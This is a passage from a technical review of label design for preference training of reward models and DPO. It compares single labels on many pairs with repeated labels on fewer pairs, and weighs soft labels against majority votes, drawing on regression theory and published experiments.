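Suppose that the quantity to predict is a linear function of k features and each label equals the true value plus noise of variance σ². (Here σ² is a noise variance and has nothing to do with the logistic function.) The model is well-specified, so B is zero. For n observations with Gaussian features, Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the average squared error of the fitted function on new inputs, beyond the unavoidable noise, as σ²k/(n − k − 1). Averaging m labels on each input reduces the noise variance to σ²/m and leaves n = T/m inputs. Substituting both gives

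error = σ²k/(T − m(k + 1)).

The table applies this to 10,000 labels and 500 features. The third column gives the error on the labelled inputs, σ²k/T.

| Labels per input (m) | Distinct inputs (n) | Error on the labelled inputs | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.050σ² | 0.053σ² |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.050σ² | 0.067σ² |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.050σ² | 0.100σ² |
| 16 | 625 | 0.050σ² | 0.252σ² |
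| 20 | 500 | 0.050σ² | no finite value |

The design does not change the error on the labelled inputs. However, labelling each input ten times nearly doubles the error on new inputs, and the average error there is infinite when n is k + 1 or less. The extra error comes entirely from the choice of inputs. With only twice as many inputs as features, some combinations of features hardly vary in the sample, so the regression estimates their effects badly and predicts poorly on new inputs that contain them.

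The result has the same direction when the features are not Gaussian. For any distribution of features, Mourtada writes the error in terms of the average trace of the inverse of the sample covariance matrix, rescaled by the true covariance. When T is fixed and labels are averaged, that trace is the only part of the error that depends on n. Because the trace of an inverse is a convex function, removing inputs can never lower it on average. Gaussian features are close to the easiest case, so a small n can raise the error more under other distributions.

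For preference data, this is a question of coverage, meaning how fully the labelled pairs represent the prompts and responses that will occur when people use the model. If one prompt in a thousand concerns a certain topic, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of missing it, while a sample of 10,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. Extra labels on the other pairs do not add the missing topic. For DPO, Kim and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the training step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. In a real language model, however, they observed that training on one pair also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one, so a single pair gives some coverage of similar responses.

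A developer can also choose pairs for coverage instead of drawing them at random. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) scores a set of comparisons by the determinant of its Fisher information, a criterion called D-optimality. A high determinant requires comparisons that spread across the model's internal representation space and have outcomes that are hard to predict. Repeating a pair adds information only along the direction of that pair's feature difference, so the criterion generally favours a new pair whose feature difference lies in a direction where the dataset has little information.

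### How far the argument reaches for large neural networks

The regression formula gives a rough estimate of the error for a reward model that trains only its final linear layer. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. With that many features and MultiPref's 41,844 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.109σ² at one label per pair and 0.161σ² at four labels per pair, the number MultiPref has.

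Those figures probably overstate the penalty. Preference labels are binary, so the regression formula is only an analogy, and developers do not fit reward models from scratch by unrestricted least squares. Pretraining and regularisation, which penalises or prevents large changes to the parameters, may leave far fewer than 4,096 directions for the data to determine. With 50 features and 10,000 labels, collecting ten labels per pair instead of one raises the error by only about 5%. The advantage of distinct pairs could therefore be large or trivial, depending on how many features the preference data must determine, and that number is unknown for a fine-tuned language model.

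The theory's assumptions fit less well when the whole network is trained. The sandwich formula requires a well-defined optimum and many more labels than parameters, whereas a reward model can have billions of parameters and tens of thousands of labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains why a reward model can still learn when annotators usually compare each response only once. Estimating a separate score for every response would require many more comparisons, but a network predicts scores from embeddings (numerical representations of the text), so each comparison also informs the scores of similar responses.

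They prove that the error of such a network falls towards zero as the number of pairs, n, grows, with one label per pair. The main factor in their bound is n^(−s/(s + d)), where s reflects how smooth the true reward function is and d is the dimension of the embedding. If s is 4 and d is 4,096, doubling the number of pairs shrinks that factor by less than 0.1%. The theorem shows that single labels are sufficient in principle, but the bound is too weak to compare two designs at realistic sizes.

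Measurements confirm that DPO gradients vary widely with the prompt. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the UltraFeedback dataset and sorted the pairs by prompt complexity. The variance of the gradient's size was 2.7 to 3.2 times higher for the most complex third than for the simplest third. They attribute this to the direction term, ∇Δ in the notation used here. Their analysis separates that term from the weight |σ(Δ) − y| rather than separating B from W, so it does not show how much of the variance repeated labels could remove.

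The choice of prompts also affects the finished model. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses to each prompt and measured how much the predicted preference rate varied from one pair of responses to another. They prove that a prompt with little such variation can produce only a small DPO gradient. One of their examples is "Are you an AI assistant?", to which nearly all the answers are alike. In one experiment on UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the most variation gave better results than training on the full dataset. The advantage of distinct pairs over repeated labels could therefore vanish if most of the additional prompts had little variation.

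Reward models can also learn from very noisy labels, as we would expect from errors cancelling across pairs. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered the score to 0.757, and using entirely random labels lowered it to 0.532, close to chance.

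Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide the most direct measurement of the value of additional pairs in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 pairs, with one label per pair. Larger datasets had more prompts, but the number of pairs per prompt stayed at 300. For each small model, they generated up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt, selected the one that the small model scored highest, and recorded the large model's score for it.

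The best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to √log n, up to a constant, where n is the number of pairs. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a √n curve. A log n curve fitted almost as well as the √log n curve. On the √log n curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 pairs adds about four fifths as much gain as going from 600 to 6,000.

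The team then drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The growth followed the same pattern, with a slightly looser fit. This agrees with their theory, in which rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and label noise changes the constant in front of √log n but not the rate of growth.

Growth this slow limits the gain from distinct pairs. For a fixed number of labels, putting ten on each pair leaves a tenth as many pairs, which sacrifices a roughly constant amount of that growth whether the total is small or large. Cleaner labels might make up for some or all of that loss. The experiment cannot show how much because it used one label per pair. Finding out requires training models on both designs with the same number of labels.

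## Should repeated labels be averaged, put to a majority vote or kept separate?

Averaging the labels on a pair gives the same training objective as keeping them separate. A majority vote changes the objective so that the model learns exaggerated preference rates, and it usually discards information, although it can work better when the model's assumptions about how annotators choose are wrong.

### Averaged and separate labels

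Because the log loss is linear in the label, averaging it over the m labels on a pair simply replaces y with the soft label s, the share of those labels that favour the first response. The result is

log(1 + exp(Δ)) − sΔ,

which is the log loss with s as its target. The gradient is (σ(Δ) − s)∇Δ either way. If four annotators split three to one on the necklace pair, a developer can enter the pair once with a target of 0.75, or four times at a quarter of the weight with targets of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The variance results for repeated labels therefore cover both methods.

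Averaging labels and keeping them separate give slightly different results because training proceeds in batches, and separate labels on one pair may fall into different batches. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, calculate the effect of training on one label drawn at random from an example's votes. For a preference pair, their result means that the average gradient matches that of the soft label, with an added variance of s(1 − s)∇Δ∇Δᵀ, which is zero for a unanimous pair and largest for an even split.

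This noise may even help. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. With all the votes, soft labels gave a held-out loss of 0.510 and drawing a new random label in each pass gave 0.505, which is not a significant difference. With five votes per image, the losses were 0.586 and 0.560. The gain was somewhat larger on images whose few votes misrepresented the full set, perhaps because changing labels keep a network from fitting those errors too closely. Each of these low-vote comparisons used five runs, and none is significant after correction for multiple tests.

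However, the labels had to change between passes. When each pair kept the same random label for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A developer with one label per pair should therefore be wary of training for many passes.

### What a majority vote does to the target

If p* = 0.6, a majority of three annotators favours the first response with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and a majority of five does so with probability 0.683. A model trained on majority labels therefore learns the probability that a panel favours a response, which is further from 0.5 than the probability that an individual does. The table shows the margins that a well-specified model would learn from unlimited pairs.

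| Preference rate p* | Single or soft labels | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

This is a bias, so collecting more pairs does not remove it. How much it matters depends on what the labels mean. If each pair has a correct answer and 40% of labels are mistakes, a majority vote of three labels cuts the error rate to 35.2%. If the 40% instead reflect real differences in taste, the vote understates how common the minority preference is.

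Either way, the more popular response still gets the higher score. In DPO, multiplying every margin by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5, which lets the model move further from the reference. A majority vote of three inflates the margin by a nearly constant factor, rising from 1.5 at p* = 0.6 to 1.6 at p* = 0.9, so retuning β could undo most of the inflation.

The image experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10H, majority labels raised the held-out loss from 0.510 to 0.728 but lowered accuracy only from 86.9% to 85.7%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports a similar pattern on three datasets of images and text. Soft labels matched or exceeded the accuracy of single-class labels and reduced the KL divergence between the models' predictions and the annotators' distribution by 32% on average.

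### How much information a vote discards

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022, revised October 2026) provides the main theory. In its model, each example has a feature vector x, and every annotator gives the first of two answers with probability σ(θ*·x). The annotators judge independently but share the same weights θ*. For preferences, x would be the difference between the two responses' features.

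"How Many Labelers Do You Have?" compares logistic regression on all nm labels, from n examples with m labels each, with logistic regression on the n majority labels. For preference pairs, the direction of the fitted weights determines which response is predicted to win, and their length determines how confident the predictions are. When the features are Gaussian and the logistic model is correct, using all the labels recovers the right length, and the variance of the direction falls as 1/(nm). With majority labels, the weights are too long by a factor that grows like √m, and the variance of the direction falls only as 1/(n√m).

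Majority voting loses information because a vote is informative only when its outcome is uncertain. With m voters, the outcome is uncertain only when the margin is within roughly 1/√m of zero, which is the case for only about a 1/√m share of the examples.

Cheng and colleagues hold the number of examples, n, fixed. If the total number of labels, T, is fixed instead, then n = T/m, where m is the number of labels per example. The variance with all labels is then proportional to 1/T, whatever the value of m, which agrees with the earlier result for a well-specified model. The variance with majority labels is proportional to √m/T, so quadrupling the size of a large panel doubles the variance.

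For small panels, Fisher information measures how much information about the margin is lost by keeping only the majority vote on a single pair. At p* = 0.6, a majority of three contains as much information as 2.2 single labels. This falls to 1.8 labels at 0.75 and slightly less than one at 0.9. A majority of five at 0.9 contains only as much as 0.6 of a label, so a developer who buys four extra labels and keeps only the vote has less information than the first label provided. These figures assume that the developer knows the panel size and fits the correct probability for a vote, so ordinary training on majority labels can do no better.

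Cheng and colleagues also vary how many examples are nearly tied. They use an exponent, here called a, and assume that the share of examples with a preference rate within ε of one half is proportional to ε^a. Gaussian features correspond to a = 1. The variance with majority labels is proportional to m^(−(2 − a)/2)/n, or m^(a/2)/T when the budget is fixed. If a is near zero, many examples are nearly tied and voting discards little information. If a is above 2, larger panels increase the variance even with n fixed, because the votes become almost perfectly predictable and make the regression unstable.

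Cheng and colleagues prove that different panel sizes, combined with different curves relating margins to choices, can produce identical majority labels. So no method can recover calibrated margins from a dataset that includes only majority labels if its users know neither the panel size nor the curve.

### When voting is the more robust choice

Real annotators may not follow the logistic curve. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance with all labels then has the form (a + b/m)/n, where a and b are constants. Like the gradient variance (B + W/m)/n, it levels off once m is large. The variance with majority labels still falls like 1/√m in the Gaussian case. With large panels, only examples near an even split are informative, and any smooth curve is nearly straight there, so using the wrong curve matters less.

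On a fixed set of pairs that already have many labels, majority labels can therefore give a better ranking. This does not justify buying repeated labels, because for a fixed total of T labels, the variance still grows with the number of labels per pair, m. When m is large, it grows like m/T for all labels and like √m/T for majority labels. At one label per pair, the two methods are identical. A developer with repeated labels can also estimate the curve from the data and then train on every label, which restores the 1/(nm) rate. The theory allows annotators to differ in reliability but not in what they value.

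Their experiments support using all the labels. The BlueBirds dataset has 108 photographs of two similar species, with 39 labels each. Both methods improved as the team increased the number of labels per photograph from 1 to 35, but using all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration. The methods differed little on the full CIFAR-10H dataset, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Using all the labels did have an advantage on the 441 images with at most 90% agreement. All these comparisons kept the number of images fixed while the number of labels grew, so they do not test a fixed budget.

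Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, assume instead that every example has a true class, which annotators misreport at some rate. They conclude that separate labels are better when the error rate is high or there are few annotators, because a vote then removes few errors. When preference rates are near one half, voting has little benefit but also discards little, so the choice matters less. That would reconcile their conclusion with Cheng and colleagues' seemingly contrary finding that voting does least harm on closely contested examples.

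Wei and colleagues report experiments that agree with their conclusion, but their theorem gives weak support for it on large datasets. It compares upper bounds on the error, and for the ordinary loss the bound for separate labels is lower only if

α/(1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here α is the amount by which voting reduces the error rate, η is the factor by which separate labels increase the effective sample size, and δ is the probability that the bounds fail. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.012. A majority vote of three labels reduces an error rate of 0.40 by 0.048, so voting has the better bound even with labels this noisy. The bounds count every wrong label as lasting damage, but random errors in fewer than half of the labels don't change which answer is more popular.

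### Vote counts in preference training

Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), from 2023, was an early way to soften preference labels. It assumes a constant share ε of labels is wrong and sets the target for every pair to 1 − ε instead of 1. Later work uses the same loss with each pair's own soft label, which gives the formula above, log(1 + exp(Δ)) − sΔ.

A soft label from a few votes is a rough estimate, however. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, correct for this with a Bayesian estimate of p*. They start from a Beta(c, c) prior, which is symmetric around one half, and use the average of the updated distribution as the target:

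target = (ms + c)/(m + 2c).

With c = 1, as in the paper, a vote of 101 to 9 gives a target of 0.91, 15 to 14 gives 0.52, and 14 to 9 gives 0.60. The method is called VDPO when applied to DPO.

The estimate pulls every target towards one half. With m labels per pair, the average target over possible panels is m/(m + 2c) times as far from one half as p* is. When c = 1, that factor is one third for one label and two thirds for four. VDPO therefore shrinks margins, unlike majority voting, which inflates them, and extra labels reduce the shrinkage. With c = 1 and one label per pair, every target is two thirds, and VDPO is the same as cDPO with ε = 1/3.

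Most of VDPO's measured gain may come from this general softening. Cho and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on Reddit comments, counting each comment's votes as its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. GPT-4-Turbo compared the tuned model's answers with those of the model before preference training. On AlpacaFarm prompts, DPO won 32.7% of comparisons, cDPO with ε = 0.3 won 52.1%, and VDPO won 55.4%. cDPO, which uses the same ε for every pair, therefore achieved 85% of VDPO's improvement over DPO. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, VDPO beat DPO by only about one point, within the margin of error. Reddit votes are also a poor substitute for labels, because voters do not compare a fixed pair of comments.

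*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduced GDPO, which uses the soft label as a weight. With the responses ordered so that s is at least one half, its loss is

−log σ((2s − 1)Δ).

Under GDPO, an evenly split pair has no effect on training, and a unanimous pair has the same effect as in DPO. At the start of training, when Δ = 0, GDPO has the same gradient as the soft-label loss. But GDPO is not designed to reproduce p*. On the three-to-one necklace pair, the soft-label loss stops raising the margin once it reaches 1.10, while GDPO keeps raising it, though more slowly than DPO does.

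That seemed to help the model write good responses. The team trained Google's PaLM 2-XS on everyday plans, using soft labels from a larger PaLM 2 model in place of human votes. The larger model then compared the trained models' plans with GPT-4's. GDPO won 72.4% of its comparisons, DPO 66.2% and cDPO 35.7%. Yet cDPO was, on average, the most accurate of the three at predicting which of two plans the larger model preferred. The team attributes this to a mismatch of objectives, since a model can match preference rates well and still give its highest probability to a mediocre response if such responses were common in the training data.

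*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes DPO-PRO, which allows for an error of up to √(κs(1 − s)) in the soft label s, where κ is a constant, and trains on whichever value in that range gives the model the highest loss. This discourages large margins on contested pairs. The allowed error is zero for a unanimous pair, so with one label per pair DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. This is a weakness with small panels. Three annotators would be unanimous on the necklace pair 44% of the time, and DPO-PRO would then treat their choice as certain, whereas VPO would set the target at 0.8.

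The results for DPO-PRO are mixed. On UltraFeedback, with an AI judge and no added label noise, its best setting had a win rate of 43.2%, compared with 43.8% for DPO. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO still led by about one point. DPO-PRO led by two points when 60% were flipped, but the labels then favour the worse response on average, so any method that learns less from them should be harmed less.

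The table shows where each method would push the margin of a single pair with three votes to one, if nothing else constrained it.

| Method | Target or loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Soft or separate labels | target 0.75 | 1.10 |
| VDPO, c = 1 | target 0.67 | 0.69 |
| DPO-PRO, κ = 0.1 | target 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GDPO | −log σ(0.5Δ) | no limit |
| DPO on the majority label | −log σ(Δ) | no limit |

### Reward models trained on votes and on all labels

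Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of two human preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with aggregated labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. They tested each model on 500 held-out pairs.

Aggregation made the models more confident, as the theory predicts. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the average probability for the response the model favoured was 0.79 with aggregated labels and 0.67 with all labels. On HelpSteer2 the difference was smaller, 0.75 against 0.72. Accuracy hardly changed. On MultiPref it was 66.3% with aggregated labels and 64.8% with all labels, and on HelpSteer2 it was 68.3% and 67.8%. With 500 test pairs, accuracy differences this small could easily be due to chance.

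Models trained on all the labels did not learn to distinguish the pairs that divided annotators. A calibrated model should give these pairs smaller margins, but Zhang and colleagues found margins similar to those on pairs with high agreement. When they used small margins to identify divisive pairs, the models trained on all the labels scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance. This was no better than with aggregated labels.

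They had more success with a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It scored 0.62 and 0.58 at identifying divisive pairs and matched the best ordinary model in accuracy. It also used annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred a response, so we cannot attribute the improvement to repeated labels alone.

### What a repeated label is worth

If the developer averages repeated labels or keeps them separate, a repeated label is on average no more valuable than a label on a new pair. Majority voting lowers its value further. Suppose a developer buys 30,000 labels, three per pair, on pairs with a preference rate of 0.75. Kept separate, the labels contain as much information about the margins as 30,000 single labels, but majority voting reduces this to the equivalent of about 18,000.

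An experiment that compares panels of three with single labels on three times as many pairs therefore needs to use all the labels in both designs. If it trains on majority votes, a poor result for the panels could come from either the smaller number of pairs or the discarded minority votes.

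## What happened when models were trained both ways?

In most experiments that fixed the total number of labels, models learned more from single labels on many examples than from repeated labels on fewer. Repeated labels did better mainly when each label was only slightly more accurate than a guess, or when new examples were scarce. Only one of these experiments used preference pairs, and its labels came from an AI model rather than people.

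### Ten labels on 5,000 pairs, or one on 50,000

The closest test is in *Judging with Confidence*, where Li and colleagues trained two open language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, as judges. Each judge reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the preference rate as a number between 0 and 1. The models were trained on two datasets of 50,000 labels. One had 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, and the other had 50,000 pairs with one label each.

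Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels, because few public datasets have enough annotators per pair. For each judgement, the team gave Gemini a randomly chosen persona, such as a safety advocate or a critic of wordy answers. The everyday-user persona was four times as likely to be chosen as each of the other six, so it produced about 40% of the labels.

The training method also differed. For the pairs with ten labels, the team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce a target text, in this case one containing the soft label. With one label per pair, the soft label would always be 0 or 1, so the team used reinforcement learning instead. The judge generated 32 answers for each pair, and an answer that predicted a preference rate of q received the Brier reward, 1 − (q − y)². This is 1 minus the squared error from earlier, so with enough pairs, the judge can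 learn the right preference rates from one label on each.

Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 other pairs, each with ten Gemini labels. In the table, squared error is the average squared distance between the judge's prediction and the soft label, and agreement is how often the judge's choice matched the majority label. The team also tried SFT with written reasoning and a reward based on the log loss.

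| Training data and method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, agreement | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs × 10 labels, SFT | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 0.1143 | 82.6% |
| 5,000 pairs × 10 labels, SFT with reasoning | 0.1033 | 82.1% | 0.1033 | 81.2% |
| 50,000 pairs × 1 label, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 87.1% | 0.0893 | 85.8% |
| 50,000 pairs × 1 label, log reward | 0.0934 | 85.5% | 0.1192 | 82.4% |

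With the Brier reward, the single-label design's squared error was 21% lower than plain SFT's on Gemma and 22% lower on Qwen. Noise in the test labels raises every method's squared error equally, so it does not explain the gap.

The log reward results weaken the case for single labels. On Qwen, the log reward did slightly worse than plain SFT on both measures, although it used the same 50,000 pairs as the Brier reward. Changing only the reward moved Qwen's squared error by 0.030, more than the 0.025 difference between the Brier judge and plain SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that the log reward's heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable.

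### Did the pairs or the training method make the difference?

SFT may be a poor way to use soft labels. Its loss treats the target number as text, so when the target is 0.7, an answer of 0.6 earns no more credit than an answer of 0.1. The Brier reward gives more credit to closer answers. On Gemma, even temperature scaling, which rescales the original model's confidence by one fitted number, had a lower squared error (0.0839) than SFT on 50,000 labels.

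Reinforcement learning also used far more computation. The team doubled both datasets by swapping the order of the responses. SFT then made three passes over 10,000 examples, or 30,000 target texts. Reinforcement learning made one pass over 100,000 examples, with 32 graded answers to each, or about 3.2 million answers.

An experiment in the appendix removes much of this problem. Li and colleagues trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, using the soft label in place of y. This judge had better agreement and calibration than the original Qwen but did worse than the judge trained on 50,000 single labels, though the results appear only in a chart. The two trained judges had the same base model and reward. Because training used the soft label, the design with repeated labels did not lose information to a majority vote.

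This control is the best available evidence that the number of distinct pairs matters in preference training, but it does not hold the length of training fixed. If the team made one pass over the data, as in its main reinforcement learning runs, the judge with 5,000 pairs received a tenth as many updates. Some of its deficit could come from stopping too early.

The results on human judgements are less clear. PandaLM, a separate benchmark, has 1,000 pairs with three human annotators each. The judges trained with the Brier reward matched the human majority on 73.2% of pairs for Gemma and 73.0% for Qwen. Plain SFT reached 68.6% and 70.3%, and SFT with reasoning reached 72.5% and 71.9%. The gap of about one point between the Brier reward and SFT with reasoning could easily be chance on 1,000 pairs. SFT with reasoning had a higher F1 score, which gives equal weight to ties and to wins for either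 response, than the Brier reward on both models.

The experiment also compared only m = 1 with m = 10. The regression formula from earlier suggests that the penalty may be much smaller at two or three labels per pair. With 50,000 labels and 1,000 features, it gives an error 2% higher at two labels per pair than at one, 4% higher at three, and 23% higher at ten. Li and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against using ten labels per pair, but they don't show whether two or three would have done any measurable harm.

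### When labels are little better than guesses

Older experiments made the same comparison for classification, where each example has one correct label. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, trained decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated annotators who were right with a fixed probability. On a mushroom dataset, they began with 100 examples and annotators who were right 60% of the time. Collecting more labels for those 100 examples and taking a majority vote gave a more accurate tree than using the same number of labels on new examples. When they began with 50 examples and annotators who were right 80% of the time, labeling new examples gave the more accurate tree.

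Annotators who are right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of examples. Most of the agreement rates described earlier for preference data are between 63% and 78%, so this case, which favours repeated labels, is much noisier than typical preference data.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, worked out where the balance tips. For two classes and a large fixed number of labels, their upper bound on the classifier's error is proportional to

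√m/(1 − 2β),

where β is the average probability that the labels on an example still leave for the wrong answer. Collecting more labels per example lowers β, but it raises √m because fewer examples remain. The table shows the value of this factor for different label accuracies.

| Accuracy of one label | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.25 | 4.67 | 4.34 |
| 0.825 | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
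| 0.90 | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

One label per example gives the lowest bound when annotator accuracy is above about 0.825. Two annotators with that accuracy would agree 71% of the time. Agreement was slightly higher among InstructGPT's annotators, at 72.6%, and lower for HH-RLHF, at 63%.

However, this is too rough to use as a rule for preference data. The conversion assumes that every pair has a correct answer and that all pairs are equally difficult. The threshold also comes from comparing upper bounds on error, and the design with the lower bound may not have the lower actual error. In their own experiments, Khetan and colleagues found that single labels were still best at much lower accuracies.

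One of those experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One simulated worker in five was always right, and the others picked a class at random, so only 28% of the labels were correct. When the total number of labels was fixed, the team's algorithm still had the lowest error with one label per image. The result was the same on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, with 1.2 million simulated labels and one to nine labels per image.

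### What the learner does with the noise

The number of classes partly explains why a network could learn from labels that were wrong 72% of the time when decision trees struggled with labels that were wrong 40% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the errors were spread over nine wrong classes, so each photograph's true class received 28% of the labels on average and each wrong class received only 8%. With two classes, all the errors fall on the same wrong answer.

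The result also depends on the type of model. A decision tree can split its data into groups so small that a few wrong labels determine a prediction. A network that treats similar examples alike averages over many labels, even if each example has only one. *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models* (Shimizu and Wakabayashi, 2022) describes training itself as a majority vote over similar examples, which makes a separate vote on each example unnecessary.

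Training may also require working out which annotators to trust. Khetan and colleagues compared each worker's labels with the predictions of the classifier being trained, and gave less weight to workers who often disagreed with it. This works even when each image has only one label. A standard method, expectation-maximisation, compares workers only with one another, so with one label per image it treats them all as equally good. With expectation-maximisation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though the number of images fell, because repeated labels helped identify the one worker in five who knew the answers.

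Shimizu and Wakabayashi tested a wider range of conditions, with up to 50 labels per example and simulated workers who were right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. They trained networks from scratch to classify images and to find names in text, fixing the total number of labels at several levels. One label per example gave the best results in every condition except one, where workers were right only 30% of the time. The advantage was larger when there were fewer labels in total, the workers were accurate or the task was difficult.

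A third task, judging whether film reviews were positive, used BERT, a language model with extensive pretraining. The results were about the same with anywhere from one to 20 labels per review. BERT needed few reviews to learn the task, so losing most of them did little harm, and cleaner labels made up for the loss.

This result may be more relevant to preference training than the others, because reward models also start from pretrained language models. It fits the earlier argument that pretraining can shrink the advantage of distinct pairs. But pretraining does not always erase that advantage. The judges in *Judging with Confidence* also started from pretrained models, and the one trained on more pairs was better.

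### Labels from real annotators

Simulated annotators make mistakes at random, whereas people tend to disagree on the same difficult examples. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used labels from real annotators for four language tasks. With a budget of 12,000 labels, they trained models either on 12,000 examples with one label each or on 4,000 examples with the majority of three labels. They also trained models on 12,000 examples with reference labels, which would have required three to five labels per example. The table gives the average score across the models they tested, which ranged from a simple bag-of-words network to DeBERTa-XLarge, a pretrained network with 750 million parameters.

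| Task | 12,000 examples, one label each | 4,000 examples, majority of three | 12,000 examples, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

Models trained on single labels did better in all 11 combinations of model and task. This consistency is more convincing than any one gap, because the gaps are small and scores varied between training runs. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering.

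The last column helps explain the result. Replacing noisy labels with reference labels on all 12,000 examples raised scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so label noise was not hurting these models much. Cutting the number of examples to 4,000 lowered scores by 1.1 to 1.8 points, even though those examples had somewhat cleaner labels.

Chen and colleagues used majority votes, which discard information, so their comparison probably understates the value of repeated labels. Training on all three labels separately might have narrowed the gap. They also found that relabelling only suspicious examples worked better than labelling everything three times.

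Khetan and colleagues reached the same conclusion with real annotators on a different kind of task. Their data came from MS-COCO, a photograph dataset in which an average of nine crowdworkers per image had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared. They fixed the total at 35,000 annotations and varied the number per image from one to seven. One annotation per image gave the best classifier. Their method weighted workers by reliability instead of taking a plain vote, so majority voting did not cause the disadvantage of repeated labels here.

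### When new examples are scarce or expensive

The strongest recent support for repeated labels comes from *ActiveLab* (2023) by Goh and Mueller, who work at Cleanlab, a company that makes data-cleaning tools. After each round of training, their algorithm decides whether to label new examples or collect more labels for old ones. They compared it with a method that labelled only new examples, using simulated annotators with different error rates. Allowing relabelling gave equal or better accuracy at every error rate, and they call it vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong.

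The 20% figure comes from an experiment on one dataset, sensor readings from a robot with four possible directions of movement, and the learner was a collection of decision trees. It should not be read as a general threshold for giving every pair several labels. The algorithm relabelled only the examples it selected for checking, and the comparison method also used a different rule to choose new examples, so some of the benefit may have come from better selection.

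The supply of examples was also small. Training began with 500 labelled examples, leaving only 1,500 unlabelled ones. At 100 labels per round, the method that used only new examples would run out after 15 rounds. A company whose users send millions of prompts would not face this shortage, but a developer who needs prompts on a narrow subject, such as a rare disease, could.

Repeated labels can also be the better choice because new examples cost money. In a second set of experiments, Sheng and colleagues assumed that a new example cost three times as much as a label and compared one label per example with five. When annotators were right 60% of the time, taking the majority vote of five labels gave better accuracy for the same money on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied with single labels on the other. Training on all the labels, weighted to reflect disagreement, did at least as well as voting.

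Under those prices, an example with one label costs four units and an example with five labels costs eight. With five labels each, the same money buys half as many examples but two and a half times as many labels. This differs from a comparison with T fixed, and it gives repeated labels a large advantage before training begins.

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) makes this comparison for search engines, where examples are plentiful. Using relevance labels from a language model, it trains systems to find relevant passages for a query, either on all the queries with one relevant passage each, or on half the queries with two, a third with three or a quarter with four. The quality of the top results fell as the number of passages per query rose. Extra labels on the same query were worth less than labels on new queries, even though they were for different passages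 and so should have added more new information than repeated judgements of the same pair.

### How much label noise reward models tolerate

If noisy labels do little harm to reward models, there is less reason to pay for several labels per pair. Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs. They used four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy on held-out pairs, with the largest loss for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF.

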